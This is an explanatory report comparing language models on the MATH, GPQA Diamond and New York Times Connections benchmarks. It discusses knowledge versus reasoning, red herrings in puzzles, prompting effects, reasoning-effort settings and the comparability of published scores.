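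With language models, researchers can change knowledge or reasoning while holding the other fixed. In *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this with two small models, a Qwen with 7 billion parameters and a Llama with 8 billion. To supply knowledge, they had DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model, extract the general facts from the chain of thought it had written for each question. Each fact had to stand on its own, without mentioning the question's details or giving away the answer. The researchers put these facts before the question in the small model's prompt. To improve reasoning, they trained the small models on long worked solutions in mathematics and science.

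| | Qwen on GPQA | Llama on GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 35.3% | 28.1% |
| Original model, with facts | 47.2% | 43.6% |
| Reasoning-trained model | 40.8% | 39.4% |
| Reasoning-trained model, with facts | 54.5% | 54.7% |

Providing facts helped both models more than reasoning training did. The two gains roughly add up, so neither replaces the other. When Li and colleagues gave each original model facts from its own chain of thought, its score barely changed, so the facts have to come from a better source to help.

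A further experiment complicates this apparent evidence for the importance of knowledge. Training on mathematics alone raised Qwen's GPQA score to 39.5% and Llama's to 36.2%. To test whether the models had learned useful facts from the mathematics, Li and colleagues turned the facts that the mathematics-trained models had used on GPQA into quiz questions and gave them to both versions of each model. The original Qwen got 72% right and the mathematics-trained one 73%. For Llama, the original did slightly better. The original models therefore knew these facts about as well, but had not recalled them when they were needed. Their scores improved when the researchers supplied the facts.

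So reasoning training helps a model on GPQA partly by improving its recall of what it already knows. This also means that the gain from DeepSeek-R1's facts isn't a pure measure of missing knowledge. A stronger model had chosen those facts as relevant to the question, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that a list of key facts narrows the search for a solution even for a reader who knows them all. The outsiders in 2023 had the web but no such list, so they had to work out for themselves what to look for.

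Small models' gains from reasoning training vary considerably. Wang and colleagues tested the same Llama and a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. The trained version scored 64.8% on MATH, up from 45.8%, but only 28.5% on GPQA, up from 26.6%. The GPQA gain is smaller than the variation in scores between the prompts they used. The contrast with MATH fits the view that reasoning practice helps little when a model lacks the knowledge, but this can't be the full explanation, because Li and colleagues' Llama gained 11 points on GPQA from similar training.

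Balachandran and colleagues offer further, though weak, evidence that ordinary models already had much of what GPQA requires. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, got nearly as many questions right at least once in five attempts as the best reasoning model got right in a single attempt. The evidence is weak because each question has four options, so five random guesses will include the right one 76% of the time.

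Questions also differ in how much knowledge and how much reasoning they require. Li and colleagues combined questions from ten science benchmarks, including GPQA, and noticed that some took little work once the solver had recalled the right fact. To find the questions that required more reasoning, they ran two OpenAI reasoning models, each with thinking time set to low and then to high. They kept the questions that a model got wrong at the low setting and right at the high one. The model has the same knowledge at both settings, so the extra thinking should account for the difference.

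Only 1,260 of 15,567 questions, about 8%, passed this filter. Some must have passed by luck, because a model that guesses will sometimes guess wrong and then right. But longer thinking also helped GPT-5, which played no part in the filtering, raising its score by 12 points on the filtered questions and 3 points on the full collection. People who reviewed a sample attributed 90% of the wrong answers to insufficient reasoning rather than missing knowledge. The filter also removes questions that a model could reason through at the low setting, so the 8% does not estimate how many science questions need reasoning.

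### Physics, chemistry and biology

Scores in Diamond's three subjects changed by very different amounts when reasoning models arrived. OpenAI reported scores for GPT-4o and o1 in each subject, with one attempt per question. The question counts come from Balachandran and colleagues.

| Subject | Questions | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 86 | 59.5% | 92.8% |
| Chemistry | 93 | 40.2% | 64.7% |
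| Biology | 19 | 61.6% | 69.2% |
| All | 198 | 50.6% | 77.3% |

GPT-4o did about equally well in physics and biology, while o1 did far better in physics than in biology. Compared with GPT-4o, o1 correctly answered about 29 more questions in physics, 23 more in chemistry and one or two more in biology. The overall Diamond score therefore mostly reflects physics and chemistry, and a model could raise it a lot without improving in biology.

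Balachandran and colleagues saw the same pattern in early 2025 across reasoning models from several companies, all of which scored more than 25 points higher in physics than in chemistry or biology. They suggest that many physics problems break down into several fairly simple mathematical steps, while chemistry and biology problems depend more on knowledge or on steps specific to the field, such as working out what happens in a reaction. Li and colleagues similarly found that, across their ten benchmarks, longer thinking helped more on questions that involve mathematics than on those that don't.

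The reasoning models also wrote their longest chains of thought on chemistry questions, but they were less accurate there than in physics. Balachandran and colleagues interpret the extra length as a sign that the models were struggling to find a good solution. If a question depends on a fact about how a certain compound reacts, more thinking will help only if the model can recall that fact.

Mathematics can't fully explain o1's gains, since it also gained 24 points in chemistry. The biology results are too imprecise to support much of a conclusion. With 19 questions, each is worth more than 5 points, and the 95% interval around o1's 69% runs from about 47% to 85%, with GPT-4o's score well inside it.

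The gap between physics and chemistry scores has since narrowed to a few points among the best models. A model that scores 96.3% on Diamond gets about seven questions wrong, and even if all seven were in chemistry, it would still have answered 92% of the chemistry questions correctly.

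## 2023 and 2024: the Connections puzzle becomes a test for language models

*The New York Times* launched Connections on June 12, 2023, five months before GPQA came out. Wyna Liu, the puzzle's editor, writes it each day to entertain people, whereas researchers built MATH and GPQA to test machines. Nieman Lab's *The New York Times finds a match with the word game Connections* (2023) quotes Jonathan Knight, the newspaper's head of games, on puzzle writers: "they're trying to trick you and you're trying to outwit them". By September 2023, Connections was the second most played *Times* game, after Wordle.

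The game appealed to researchers because each day brings a new puzzle with one definite solution, and most of the words are ordinary English.

### A grid with a false group

The player submits four words. If they form a group, the game reveals the group's theme and colour and removes the words. The colours show how hard the newspaper considers each group, from yellow (easiest) through green and blue to purple (hardest). If exactly three of the four words belong together, the game displays "One away!" without revealing which word is wrong. Other wrong guesses get no hint, and the fourth mistake ends the game.

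Samadarshi and colleagues use this published puzzle as an example, with its words here in a different order:

| SHEEP | LIKES | PHOENIX | EQUITY |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHARES | BUFFALO | APARTMENT | FOLLOWERS |
| STOCKS | INSULTS | LEMMINGS | MOBILE |
| OPTIONS | PUPPETS | BILLINGS | SHOVELS |

FOLLOWERS, LIKES, SHARES and INSULTS can all be found on social media, but they come from three different groups, so a player who submits them together makes a mistake and gets no hint. FOLLOWERS belongs with LEMMINGS, PUPPETS and SHEEP, words for conformists (yellow). SHARES belongs with EQUITY, OPTIONS and STOCKS, forms of company ownership (green). LIKES and INSULTS belong with APARTMENT and SHOVELS, because "digs" can mean any of the four (purple). The blue group is the American cities BILLINGS, BUFFALO, MOBILE and PHOENIX.

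A careful player can reject the social media group without submitting it, but only after noticing the other themes. The group would leave just three conformists and three forms of ownership, and neither of the spare words, APARTMENT and SHOVELS, completes either set. The grid also has a second false group of animals, made up of BUFFALO, SHEEP, LEMMINGS and, loosely, PHOENIX.

These traps are deliberate. *Making New Connections* (Merino, Earle and colleagues, 2024) describes how the newspaper makes a puzzle. A writer drafts it, an editor tests and revises it, and a panel of testers judges its quality and difficulty. The paper also cites the newspaper's own advice that more overlap between groups makes a puzzle harder.

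### Fixation on a British quiz show

The British television quiz *Only Connect* has a round with the same task, where contestants sort sixteen clues on a "wall" into four groups. In the month that Connections launched, Alavi Naeini, Saqur and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings*, used these walls to test language models for what psychologists call fixation. People get worse at word-association problems after they have seen misleading answers, because the wrong idea keeps coming back to them.

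The researchers collected 618 walls and tested models on 494 of them. The show's contestants had solved 285 of these, or 58%. GPT-4 solved 6 walls when given only the instructions, and adding up to ten solved walls to its prompt made little difference.

To find out how much the red herrings mattered, Alavi Naeini and colleagues made two easier versions of the test. For the first, they swapped groups at random between walls, so the groups no longer appeared beside those the show's writers had chosen to confuse them with. GPT-4 solved 59 of these walls. For the second, they built new walls without red herrings from WordNet, a database of word meanings, using simple links such as synonyms. GPT-4 solved 471 of these.

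The swapped walls are the better evidence, because only the combination of groups changed. A tenfold increase shows that the red herrings made the walls much harder. But GPT-4 still failed on 88% of the swapped walls, so most of its failures had other causes. Some groups require knowledge of British culture, such as the names of snooker players or female DJs on Radio 1. The WordNet walls removed the obscure links as well as the red herrings, so the jump to 471 doesn't show the effect of red herrings alone. That figure also depended on the prompt, falling to 279 when three solved walls were included.

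In *Think Globally, Group Locally*, Guerra-Solano, Li and Li (2025) later shuffled Connections groups in the same way. They scored each group between 0 and 1 by how well its words matched the right ones. GPT-4's average rose from 0.71 on the newspaper's grids to 0.81 on shuffled ones, while the three smallest models gained almost nothing or got slightly worse. Perhaps overlap between groups does little harm to a model that can't identify the groups anyway. GPT-4 scored 0.94 on games made from groups written by the researchers' English-speaking annotators, so the newspaper's groups seem to be hard for models even without misleading overlap.

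Samadarshi and colleagues give examples of both kinds of red herring misleading models. One puzzle had a Christmas group of MISTLETOE, REINDEER, SNOWMAN and STOCKING. CANDY CANE also seems to fit, but it belonged with things that have stripes. Four of the five models they tested put it in the Christmas group. In another puzzle, Gemini 1.5 Pro grouped WHOLE, SKIM and SOY with an unrelated fourth word and named the group "Milk", but the three words belonged to three different groups.

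### Playing one group at a time

Todd and colleagues had models play the 250 puzzles published up to February 16, 2024. A program showed the model the words, accepted one group at a time, and gave the same feedback as the newspaper, including a notice when a guess was one word away. It was slightly more lenient than the newspaper, allowing up to five wrong guesses. It also allowed up to five invalid guesses, such as groups containing words that weren't in the grid.

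GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 6.4% of the puzzles and GPT-4 Turbo solved 29.2%. When prompted to propose a group and justify it before answering, GPT-4 Turbo solved 38.9%.

For comparison, the researchers also tried a method that involves no reasoning. An embedding model turns a word or phrase into a list of numbers, so that words with similar uses get similar lists. A program calculated the average similarity between the words in every possible group of four, then submitted the groups in order, starting with the highest average, until one was correct. The best version solved 11.6% of the puzzles, more than GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the researchers allowed it 500 mistakes, it solved half of the puzzles with at most 29 mistakes and all of them with at most 417. Word similarity is therefore of some use in finding even the strangest groups, but far too little for a player who can make only a few mistakes.

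Merino and colleagues found that this similarity also falls from the newspaper's easiest colour to its hardest. Across 150 puzzles, it averaged 0.40 in yellow groups, 0.35 in green, 0.29 in blue and 0.27 in purple. Words in the harder groups are less closely related in ordinary use. The models Todd and colleagues tested also did worst on purple groups. They often missed groups such as ARE, WHY, SEA and QUEUE, which sound like letters, or BUTCHER, SCRAP, TOILET and WAX, which can all come before "paper".

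A model's chance of solving a puzzle depended heavily on its first guess:

| | First guess right | One word away | Otherwise wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.0% | 4.8% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.6% | 13.7% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo with chain of thought | 58.1% | 23.1% | 14.4% |

Some of this difference must come from the puzzles, since one with an easy first group probably has easier groups in general. A correct guess also leaves four fewer words to sort. Todd and colleagues saw another cause in what they call "rabbit holes," where models used up all their guesses on variations of one nearly correct group. A person can set that group aside and look for another.

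The figures in the table and the overall score of 29.2% imply that GPT-4 Turbo's first guess was right in between 42% and 56% of its games. It still lost about half of those games.

The researchers also tried a harder variant in which the model had to submit all four groups together and was told only whether the whole solution was right, with up to five wrong attempts allowed. GPT-4 Turbo solved 25.6% of the puzzles this way, or 23.5% with chain of thought. Writing out its reasoning had helped when the model could submit the most certain group first, but it didn't help when the model had to submit all four at once.

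### Sixteen words in solved order

Perowne and Iancu had earlier reported a much better result from a weaker model. They wrote on a crossword website that ChatGPT solved 65% of the first 60 puzzles with one guess at each. When Todd and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-3.5 Turbo and the same prompt, the model solved two puzzles (3.3%).

The order of the words explained the difference. Perowne and Iancu had listed the four yellow words first, then the four green ones, and so on, while Todd and colleagues had shuffled the words. When Todd and colleagues put them back in solved order, GPT-3.5 Turbo also scored 65%.

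A program that split the list after every fourth word would have scored 100% without using the words' meanings. GPT-3.5 Turbo had evidently detected some of this pattern. Researchers can easily leave the words in this order by mistake because they get their puzzles from websites that list the answers group by group.

### What a player needs to know

Samadarshi and colleagues set a stricter test, using 438 puzzles published up to August 2024. Each model was given the rules, some tips and three solved examples, and had to explain its groups. It had one attempt at each puzzle, answering the whole grid at once with no feedback. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, solving 79 puzzles (18%). GPT-4o solved 15%, Llama 3.1 405B 11%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 about 5% each.

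The three examples in the prompt list their words already sorted by group. The test grids presumably did not, or the scores would have been far higher. If so, the examples may have encouraged models to group neighbouring words, which would have lowered their scores somewhat.

The researchers also recruited 17 volunteers, who likewise had one attempt per puzzle. The 12 novices among them together played 100 puzzles and solved 18, while Claude solved 12 of the same puzzles. That gap is small enough to be due to chance. Claude averaged more correct groups per puzzle, 1.52 against the novices' 1.37, because novices more often failed to find any group.

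The experts, five regular players, did clearly better than Claude, solving 32 of 50 puzzles (64%) while Claude solved 10 (20%). They averaged 3.06 correct groups against Claude's 1.78. The 95% intervals for the solve rates are wide because there were only 50 puzzles, but they don't overlap (about 50% to 76% for the experts and 11% to 33% for Claude). All the volunteers were acquaintances of the researchers, and five people are too few to show much about regular players in general.

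To find out which groups were hardest for models, three linguists sorted all 1,752 groups by the main kind of knowledge each requires. The table lists these kinds in order of how well models did, from best to worst.

| Kind of knowledge | Example | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic relations, such as synonyms | FOLLOWERS, LEMMINGS, PUPPETS, SHEEP (conformists) | 1,045 |
| Encyclopedic facts | GLOBE, MIRROR, POST, SUN (newspapers) | 266 |
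| Loose associations | MARS, STRAWBERRY and other red things | 137 |
| Sound, spelling or word parts | ANSWER, TWO, WRIST, WRONG (silent W) | 44 |
| Multiword expressions | ANT, DRILL, ISLAND, OPAL (following "fire") | 168 |
| Form and meaning together | BOOK, GRAM, IN, TUBE (ends of social media names) | 92 |

No model reached 50% on any of the six kinds, counting only groups that it also explained correctly.

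Samadarshi and colleagues suggest that models did best on semantic relations and encyclopedic facts because web text is full of both. A model's training data may include thousands of sentences that treat sheep as followers, but few that put BOOK, GRAM, IN and TUBE together. To find that group, the model has to supply the missing half of each name and then identify what the names have in common.

The order of the table also matches the newspaper's difficulty ranking, since groups based on multiword expressions, or on form and meaning together, are usually purple. The results therefore can't show whether the models struggle with wordplay or with hard groups in general. The boundaries between categories are also not entirely clear. For example, the linguists disagreed about whether gymnastics positions (PIKE, SPLIT, STRADDLE, TUCK) require encyclopedic knowledge or only the meanings of the words.

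### Does the puzzle defeat quick thinking?

Loredo Lopez, McDonald and Emami (2024) argued in *NYT-CONNECTIONS* that a good score at the game should require deliberate reasoning. They used psychology's distinction between System 1 thinking, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2 thinking, which is slow and deliberate. Many benchmarks, they argued, reward System 1 shortcuts, whereas Connections penalises solvers who choose an obvious but wrong group.

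They collected 358 puzzles and tested six models on 100 of medium difficulty. In one setup the player had a single attempt at the whole grid. In the other two the player submitted one group at a time and could try again after a mistake, either without hints or with a message when a guess was one word away from a correct group. The single-attempt score is the share of puzzles solved, and the other two scores are the share of groups found.

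| | Puzzles solved, one attempt | Groups found, no hints | Groups found, with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | 39.3% | 56.0% | 60.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.0% | 36.8% | 40.3% |
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 45.0% | 33.8% |
| GPT-4 | 4.0% | 35.5% | 32.5% |
| Program imitating intuition | 1.0% | 13.3% | 13.3% |

The program in the last row chose groups of words with similar embeddings, but lowered a group's score if it also resembled the words left over. Loredo Lopez and colleagues offered its poor results as evidence that intuition fails on these puzzles. They found that chain of thought did not reliably help GPT-4, and that a plain prompt often worked better on the harder puzzles. They concluded that the models' reasoning was shallow even when the models wrote it out.

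The low scores fit that interpretation, but they could have other causes. In one game GPT-4 had eight words left: OILY, KENT, MASS, COMBINATION, DRY, MARY, NORMAL and WASH. Four are skin types, and the other four are the beginnings of American state names. GPT-4 submitted KENT, MASS, MARY and COMBINATION as religious words, explaining that the last "could refer to the combination of beliefs in a religion". Perhaps it answered too hastily. But it had also failed to think of the states, and answering more slowly doesn't help a solver who never thinks of them. The groups on which Samadarshi and colleagues' models did worst mostly depend on this kind of insight.

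The evidence on chain of thought is mixed too. Chain-of-thought prompting raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by almost 10 points when Todd and colleagues tried it on the ordinary game. Giving the puzzles to models trained to deliberate would test the claim more directly. OpenAI had released the first such model three months earlier, but it was not among the six models tested.

The human scores also need some caution. Loredo Lopez and colleagues report that hints helped people more than models, but people's scores rose by less than 5 points. Each of the three volunteers played only 25 puzzles with hints and 25 without, so the rise amounts to about five extra groups per person, and slightly easier puzzles could have produced it.

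### One game, many tests

By the end of 2024, "the Connections benchmark" could refer to any of several tests. Lech Mazur, who runs a software company, had announced another one with 267 puzzles, each presented with three prompts and in both uppercase and lowercase. A model gets one attempt, with partial credit for an incomplete solution. In 2025 Mazur added a harder version, Extended Connections. LiveBench, a regularly updated collection of tests for language models, also includes some Connections puzzles, according to the *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025).

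GPT-4o took many of these tests, with very different results:

| Test | Attempts | What the score counts | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loredo Lopez and colleagues | One, whole grid | Puzzles solved | 8% |
| Samadarshi and colleagues | One, whole grid | Puzzles solved | 15% |
| Mazur | One, whole grid | Partial credit | 27% |
| Doyle, plain prompt | Group by group | Puzzles solved | 27% |
| Loredo Lopez and colleagues, no hints | Group by group | Groups found | 45% |
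| Doyle, best system | Group by group | Puzzles solved | 86% |

OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o during 2024 can hardly explain a range from 8% to 86%, though they mean that these are not all exactly the same model.

A model's score can differ greatly depending on whether the test counts whole puzzles or individual groups. In Samadarshi and colleagues' test, GPT-4o solved 65 of 438 puzzles completely (15%) but found 652 of the 1,752 groups (37%), including some in puzzles it didn't finish.

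In *LLMs as Method Actors*, Doyle (2024) found that GPT-4o's score depended on how it was prompted. Doyle tested both prompts on the same 100 puzzles, accepted one group at a time, and ended each game at the fourth mistake. GPT-4o solved 27% of the puzzles with a plain prompt and 41% when asked to think step by step.

The best system asked GPT-4o to look for 24 common types of group, such as synonyms or words that can precede the same word. The prompt also told it that terrorists had hidden a bomb in a children's hospital, and that solving the puzzle was the only way to defuse it. An ordinary program usually submitted a guess only after the model had proposed a second group that shared no words with it, or had proposed the same group three times.

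This rule helps against red herrings, which take words from other groups. After two mistakes, the program also added words from solved groups back to the list and rejected any guess that used one. With eight unsolved words and two of these decoys, the program would catch two-thirds of random guesses. The 86% therefore measures GPT-4o together with a program that did some of its checking.

Scores also depend on which puzzles are used. Mazur reports that players of the newspaper's game solved about 71% of puzzles on average between December 2024 and February 2025, ranging from 39% on the hardest day to 98% on the easiest. Mazur also notes that the earliest puzzles were easier. GPT-4 Turbo scored 31.0 on the first 267 puzzles and 28.3 after Mazur extended the set to 436. If nothing else changed, it must have scored about 24 on the added puzzles.

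Some researchers who study the game have confused these tests. Samadarshi and colleagues describe their single-attempt test as equivalent to the harder variant used by Todd and colleagues. Doyle makes the same assumption and cites the 23.5% from that variant as the share of puzzles that GPT-4 Turbo solved without a mistake. But in that variant, GPT-4 Turbo could submit up to five wrong solutions to a puzzle and still get credit for solving it.

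## September 2024 to 2025: reasoning models raise all three scores, unevenly

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI announced o1 and released an early version of it, o1-preview. The table gives OpenAI's own scores for MATH and GPQA Diamond. The Connections scores are from the original version of Mazur's benchmark.

| | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 60.3% | 85.5% | 94.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
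| Connections, original version | 26.5 | 87.1 | 90.7 |

Connections scores rose the most, and nearly all of the rise came with o1-preview. The previous record on Mazur's benchmark was 37.8, held by a system that combined several language models. Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability*, a review from the week after the release, praised the new models' mathematics and science but found them "not noticeably better than other frontier models at reasoning about language". The reviewer suspected that OpenAI could automatically produce training tasks for mathematics and programming but not for language. That may have been true, but the improvement on Connections, which tests language, was very large.

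The size of the gain on MATH depends on which GPT-4o score is the baseline. OpenAI's *simple-evals*, a public collection of the company's test programs and results, lists three versions of GPT-4o at 68.5%, 75.9% and 76.6%, all well above the 60.3% in the announcement. OpenAI does not explain the difference, though it warns in the collection's documentation that scores are sensitive to the wording of the prompt. With 76.6% as the baseline, o1-preview's gain is 9 points instead of 25. The two sources differ much less on GPQA.

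OpenAI also tried a majority vote over 64 attempts at each question. This raised o1's score from 74.4% to 83.3% on the 2024 AIME, but only from 77.3% to 78.0% on GPQA Diamond. Voting corrects mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next, such as slips in algebra. On GPQA, o1 must mostly have repeated the same mistakes, as would happen if it had a fact wrong or if the answer key was wrong.

### Going back on a decision

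Understanding AI explains that long chains of thought used to fail because mistakes accumulated. A model with a 2% chance of a mistake at each step will complete a 50-step problem without one only 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). A model trained by imitating good solutions has seen few examples of recovering from a mistake. Reinforcement learning can reward the final answer, so a solution that goes wrong and recovers gets the same reward as one that never went wrong.

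The reviewer's wedding-seating test illustrates the difference. Fifteen guests have to sit at five tables of three, and some of them refuse to sit together. GPT-4o filled three tables and then had two left for a group that included Henry, Louise and Margaret, no two of whom could share a table. It filled the last two tables anyway, so at least two of them sat together. At one point o1 had Nancy at the fourth table, which made the fifth hard to fill. It reconsidered, and its final plan put Nancy at the fifth table and met every guest's wishes.

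A Connections grid poses much the same problem, since a group can look right and still leave other words that can't be grouped. When Todd and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo, it often used up its guesses on variations of one nearly correct group. A model that can drop such a group before it answers should do much better, and this probably explains a large part of o1's improvement. Outsiders can't check this directly, because OpenAI shows users only a summary of o1's chain of thought.

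### One model with more or less time to think

Two models usually differ in size and training data as well as in how long they reason. Many reasoning models have an effort setting that lets users vary the length of the reasoning alone. OpenAI published scores for three models at three effort settings. The last column is SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| Model and effort | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | SimpleQA |
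|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low | 95.8% | 67.6% | 13.0% |
| o3-mini, medium | 97.3% | 74.9% | 13.4% |
| o3-mini, high | 97.9% | 77.2% | 13.8% |
| o4-mini, low | 96.2% | 73.6% | 20.2% |
| o4-mini, medium | 97.5% | 77.6% | 20.2% |
| o4-mini, high | 98.2% | 81.3% | 19.3% |
| o3, low | 96.9% | 78.6% | 49.4% |
| o3, medium | 97.8% | 82.8% | 49.4% |
| o3, high | 98.1% | 83.4% | 48.6% |

Raising o3-mini's reasoning effort from low to high halved its errors on MATH-500, from about 21 problems to about 10, and cut its errors on GPQA by less than a third. Judging by scores, effort seems to matter much more on GPQA, partly because these models had so little left to gain on MATH-500.

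Extra effort raised GPQA scores by 5 to 10 points but left SimpleQA scores flat, which is evidence against the old view that GPQA tests only knowledge. It doesn't rule out a role for recall. SimpleQA questions ask for a fact directly, while GPQA solvers must work out which facts they need, and Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that reasoning helps with that.

For Connections, the comparison is possible only on the harder version, Extended Connections, which adds up to four words that belong to no group, so the solver can no longer get the last group by elimination. With four extra words, there are 4,845 possible groups of four, up from 1,820. Going from medium to high effort raised o3-mini's score on this version by 7.8 points, from 53.6 to 61.4, compared with 2.3 points on GPQA and 0.6 on MATH-500.

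A later OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, had a far wider range. In Mazur's tests on Extended Connections, it scored 89.3 at its highest reasoning setting and 27.5 with reasoning switched off. Without reasoning, it was hardly better at the puzzle than OpenAI's older GPT-4o, which had scored 25.2 in March 2025.

The first increase in reasoning usually raises scores the most. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5 Benchmarks and Analysis* (2025) measured GPT-5 at four reasoning effort settings on an index of eight tests, including GPQA Diamond and the AIME. The model scored 44 at minimal effort, 64 at low, 67 at medium and 68 at high. At high effort it produced 82 million tokens across the index, 23 times as many as at minimal effort.

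The length of different models' reasoning is a poor guide to which model is better. Balachandran and colleagues found that DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same accuracy on the 2025 AIME, although R1 used at least five times as many tokens.

### A model that gained almost nothing

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 61.3 on Extended Connections without reasoning and 63.8 with it. Much higher scores were possible, since GPT-5.2 scored 89.3.

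Anthropic's training priorities do not seem to explain this. When the company released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its first model with a reasoning mode, in February 2025, it said in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* that it had "optimized somewhat less for math and computer science competition problems" and concentrated on tasks closer to what businesses use. Reasoning still helped the model a lot on Extended Connections, where it scored 19.2 with its reasoning mode off and 33.6 with it on.

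Without reasoning, Opus 4.5 scored more than twice as much as GPT-5.2. It may have worked through the puzzle in its ordinary reply, which a model can still do when its reasoning mode is off. A model that does this by habit has little to gain from a separate chain of thought. Alternatively, Opus 4.5 may have become better at seeing the groups at once. We can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right, but the length of its replies would help.

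### Are the companies' scores comparable?

Most published scores come from the companies that sell the models. Epoch AI compared the reported GPQA Diamond scores of eight models, one per developer, with results from its own runs. GPT-5's reported score was 85.7%, and Epoch AI measured 84.5%. DeepSeek R1's reported score was 71.5%, and Epoch AI measured 71.7%. Llama 4 Maverick's reported score exceeded Epoch AI's result by the most, at 69.8% against 67.0%. None of the eight differences was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare.

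The check could only have caught fairly large inflation. Epoch AI's standard errors range from 2.0 to 3.2 points, so a reported score had to be off by about 4 to 6 points to be flagged. Developers reported seven of the eight scores, and an outside evaluator reported the eighth, for Mistral Large. Six of the developers' seven scores were higher than Epoch AI's, and the average excess over all seven was 1.1 points. That is a small bias, if it is one, and it hardly matters when the gaps on Connections are tens of points.

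Epoch AI also considered whether developers might be reporting majority votes as ordinary scores, and found no evidence of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was not among the eight, shows how misleading this could be. R&D World gives its GPQA score as 84.8%, far ahead of o1, but with "parallel test-time compute", which means running many attempts at once and selecting an answer. On single attempts, Vals AI (2025) measured 75.3%, and Balachandran and colleagues averaged 76.8% over five runs, which is about level with o1.

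Sources that agree on a model's GPQA score can still differ on its MATH-500 score. R&D World reports 96.2% on MATH-500 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while Vals AI reports 91.6%, a difference of 23 problems. Vals AI set the same token limits for every reasoning model, which may have lowered Claude's score.

### Nine models on three tests

The next table compares scores on the three tests. The MATH and GPQA scores come from OpenAI's collection, except those for Claude and R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Claude's scores are from Vals AI. R1's GPQA score is from Epoch AI, and its MATH-500 score is from DeepSeek itself. GPT-4o and Llama were tested on the full MATH test, and the later models on MATH-500. The first three models in the table are not reasoning models.

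| Model | MATH | GPQA Diamond | Connections, original | Connections, extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 68.5% | 46.0% | 27.9 | 18.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 73.8% | 50.7% | 26.3 | 16.2 |
| GPT-4.5 | 87.1% | 69.5% | | 34.2 |
| o1-mini | 90.0% | 60.0% | 42.2 | 27.0 |
| o1-preview | 85.5% | 73.3% | 87.1 | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 91.6% | 75.3% | | 33.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 97.3% | 71.7% | 54.4 | 38.6 |
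| o3-mini, medium | 97.3% | 74.9% | 72.4 | 53.6 |
| o1 | 96.4% | 75.7% | 90.7 | 70.8 |

The two Connections columns are on different scales. R1's 54.4 on the original version looks like o3-mini's 53.6 on the extended one, but o3-mini is much better at the puzzle on either version. The extra words also cost weaker models proportionately more. On the extended version o1 kept 78% of its original score, R1 71% and o1-mini 64%. (Mazur added new puzzles at the same time, so not all of the drop is due to the extra words.)

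Across the eight models with an Extended Connections score, the correlation between MATH and GPQA is 0.93. Extended Connections correlates less well with either, at 0.77 with MATH and 0.79 with GPQA. Even these lower correlations are raised considerably by GPT-4o and Llama, which score low on all three tests. Claude, R1, o3-mini and o1 are within 4 points of each other on GPQA and within 6 on MATH, but their Extended Connections scores range from 33.6 to 70.8.

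This is partly because MATH-500 was nearly saturated, so models with equal scores there may differ in ability. Saturation doesn't explain the GPQA results, since the four models still missed about a quarter of its questions.

OpenAI released o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini on the same day, and neither leads on all three tests. o1-mini scores 4.5 points higher on MATH but 13 points lower on GPQA, and less than half as much on Connections. It also scores only 7.6% on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, compared with 42.4% for o1-preview. These differences make sense if the three tests require different amounts of knowledge. School mathematics requires little beyond the method, while GPQA requires specialist facts and Connections requires familiarity with the thousands of phrases, brands and names that might appear in a grid.

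Knowledge alone isn't enough, however. GPT-4o gets 38.8% on SimpleQA, nearly three times o3-mini's score, but only 27.9 on the original version of Connections, where o3-mini gets 72.4. GPT-4.5 has the highest SimpleQA score in OpenAI's collection, 62.5%. On Extended Connections, GPT-4.5, which has no reasoning mode, slightly outscores Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on, but gets less than half of o1's score. The models that do best at the puzzle either combine extensive knowledge with long reasoning, like o1, or make up for limited knowledge with a lot of reasoning, like o3-mini.

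### Why did R1 trail o1?

R1 performed about as well as o1 on MATH-500 and GPQA but scored 36 points lower on the original Connections benchmark. Memorised answers probably don't explain the gap, because it persisted on the hundred newest puzzles in the extended version (70.2 for o1 against 37.8 for R1). When Mazur also let models play by rules like the newspaper's, o1 won 98.9% of its games, and R1's win rate was the closest among the models to the human average of about 71%.

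In *PhD Knowledge Not Required*, Wu, Lucchetti and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap on another kind of word puzzle. They collected 594 weekly challenges from the Sunday Puzzle on NPR, the American public radio network. One asks for a greeting from another country whose letters can be rearranged to spell the capital of a neighbouring country (the answer is "ni hao", which gives Hanoi). The puzzles are hard to solve, but anyone can recognise a correct answer. The model o1 solved 61% of them, o3-mini at high effort 48%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking 45%, and R1 36%.

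Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that o1 has much better general knowledge, but their follow-up experiment makes that doubtful. They found 69 challenges that o1 had solved and R1 never had, and for each one showed R1 a correct answer next to an incorrect one. R1 chose correctly in 66 cases, far more than the half expected from guessing. Recognising an answer is easier than thinking of it, but the result shows that R1 had the knowledge to recognise these answers and had failed to come up with them.

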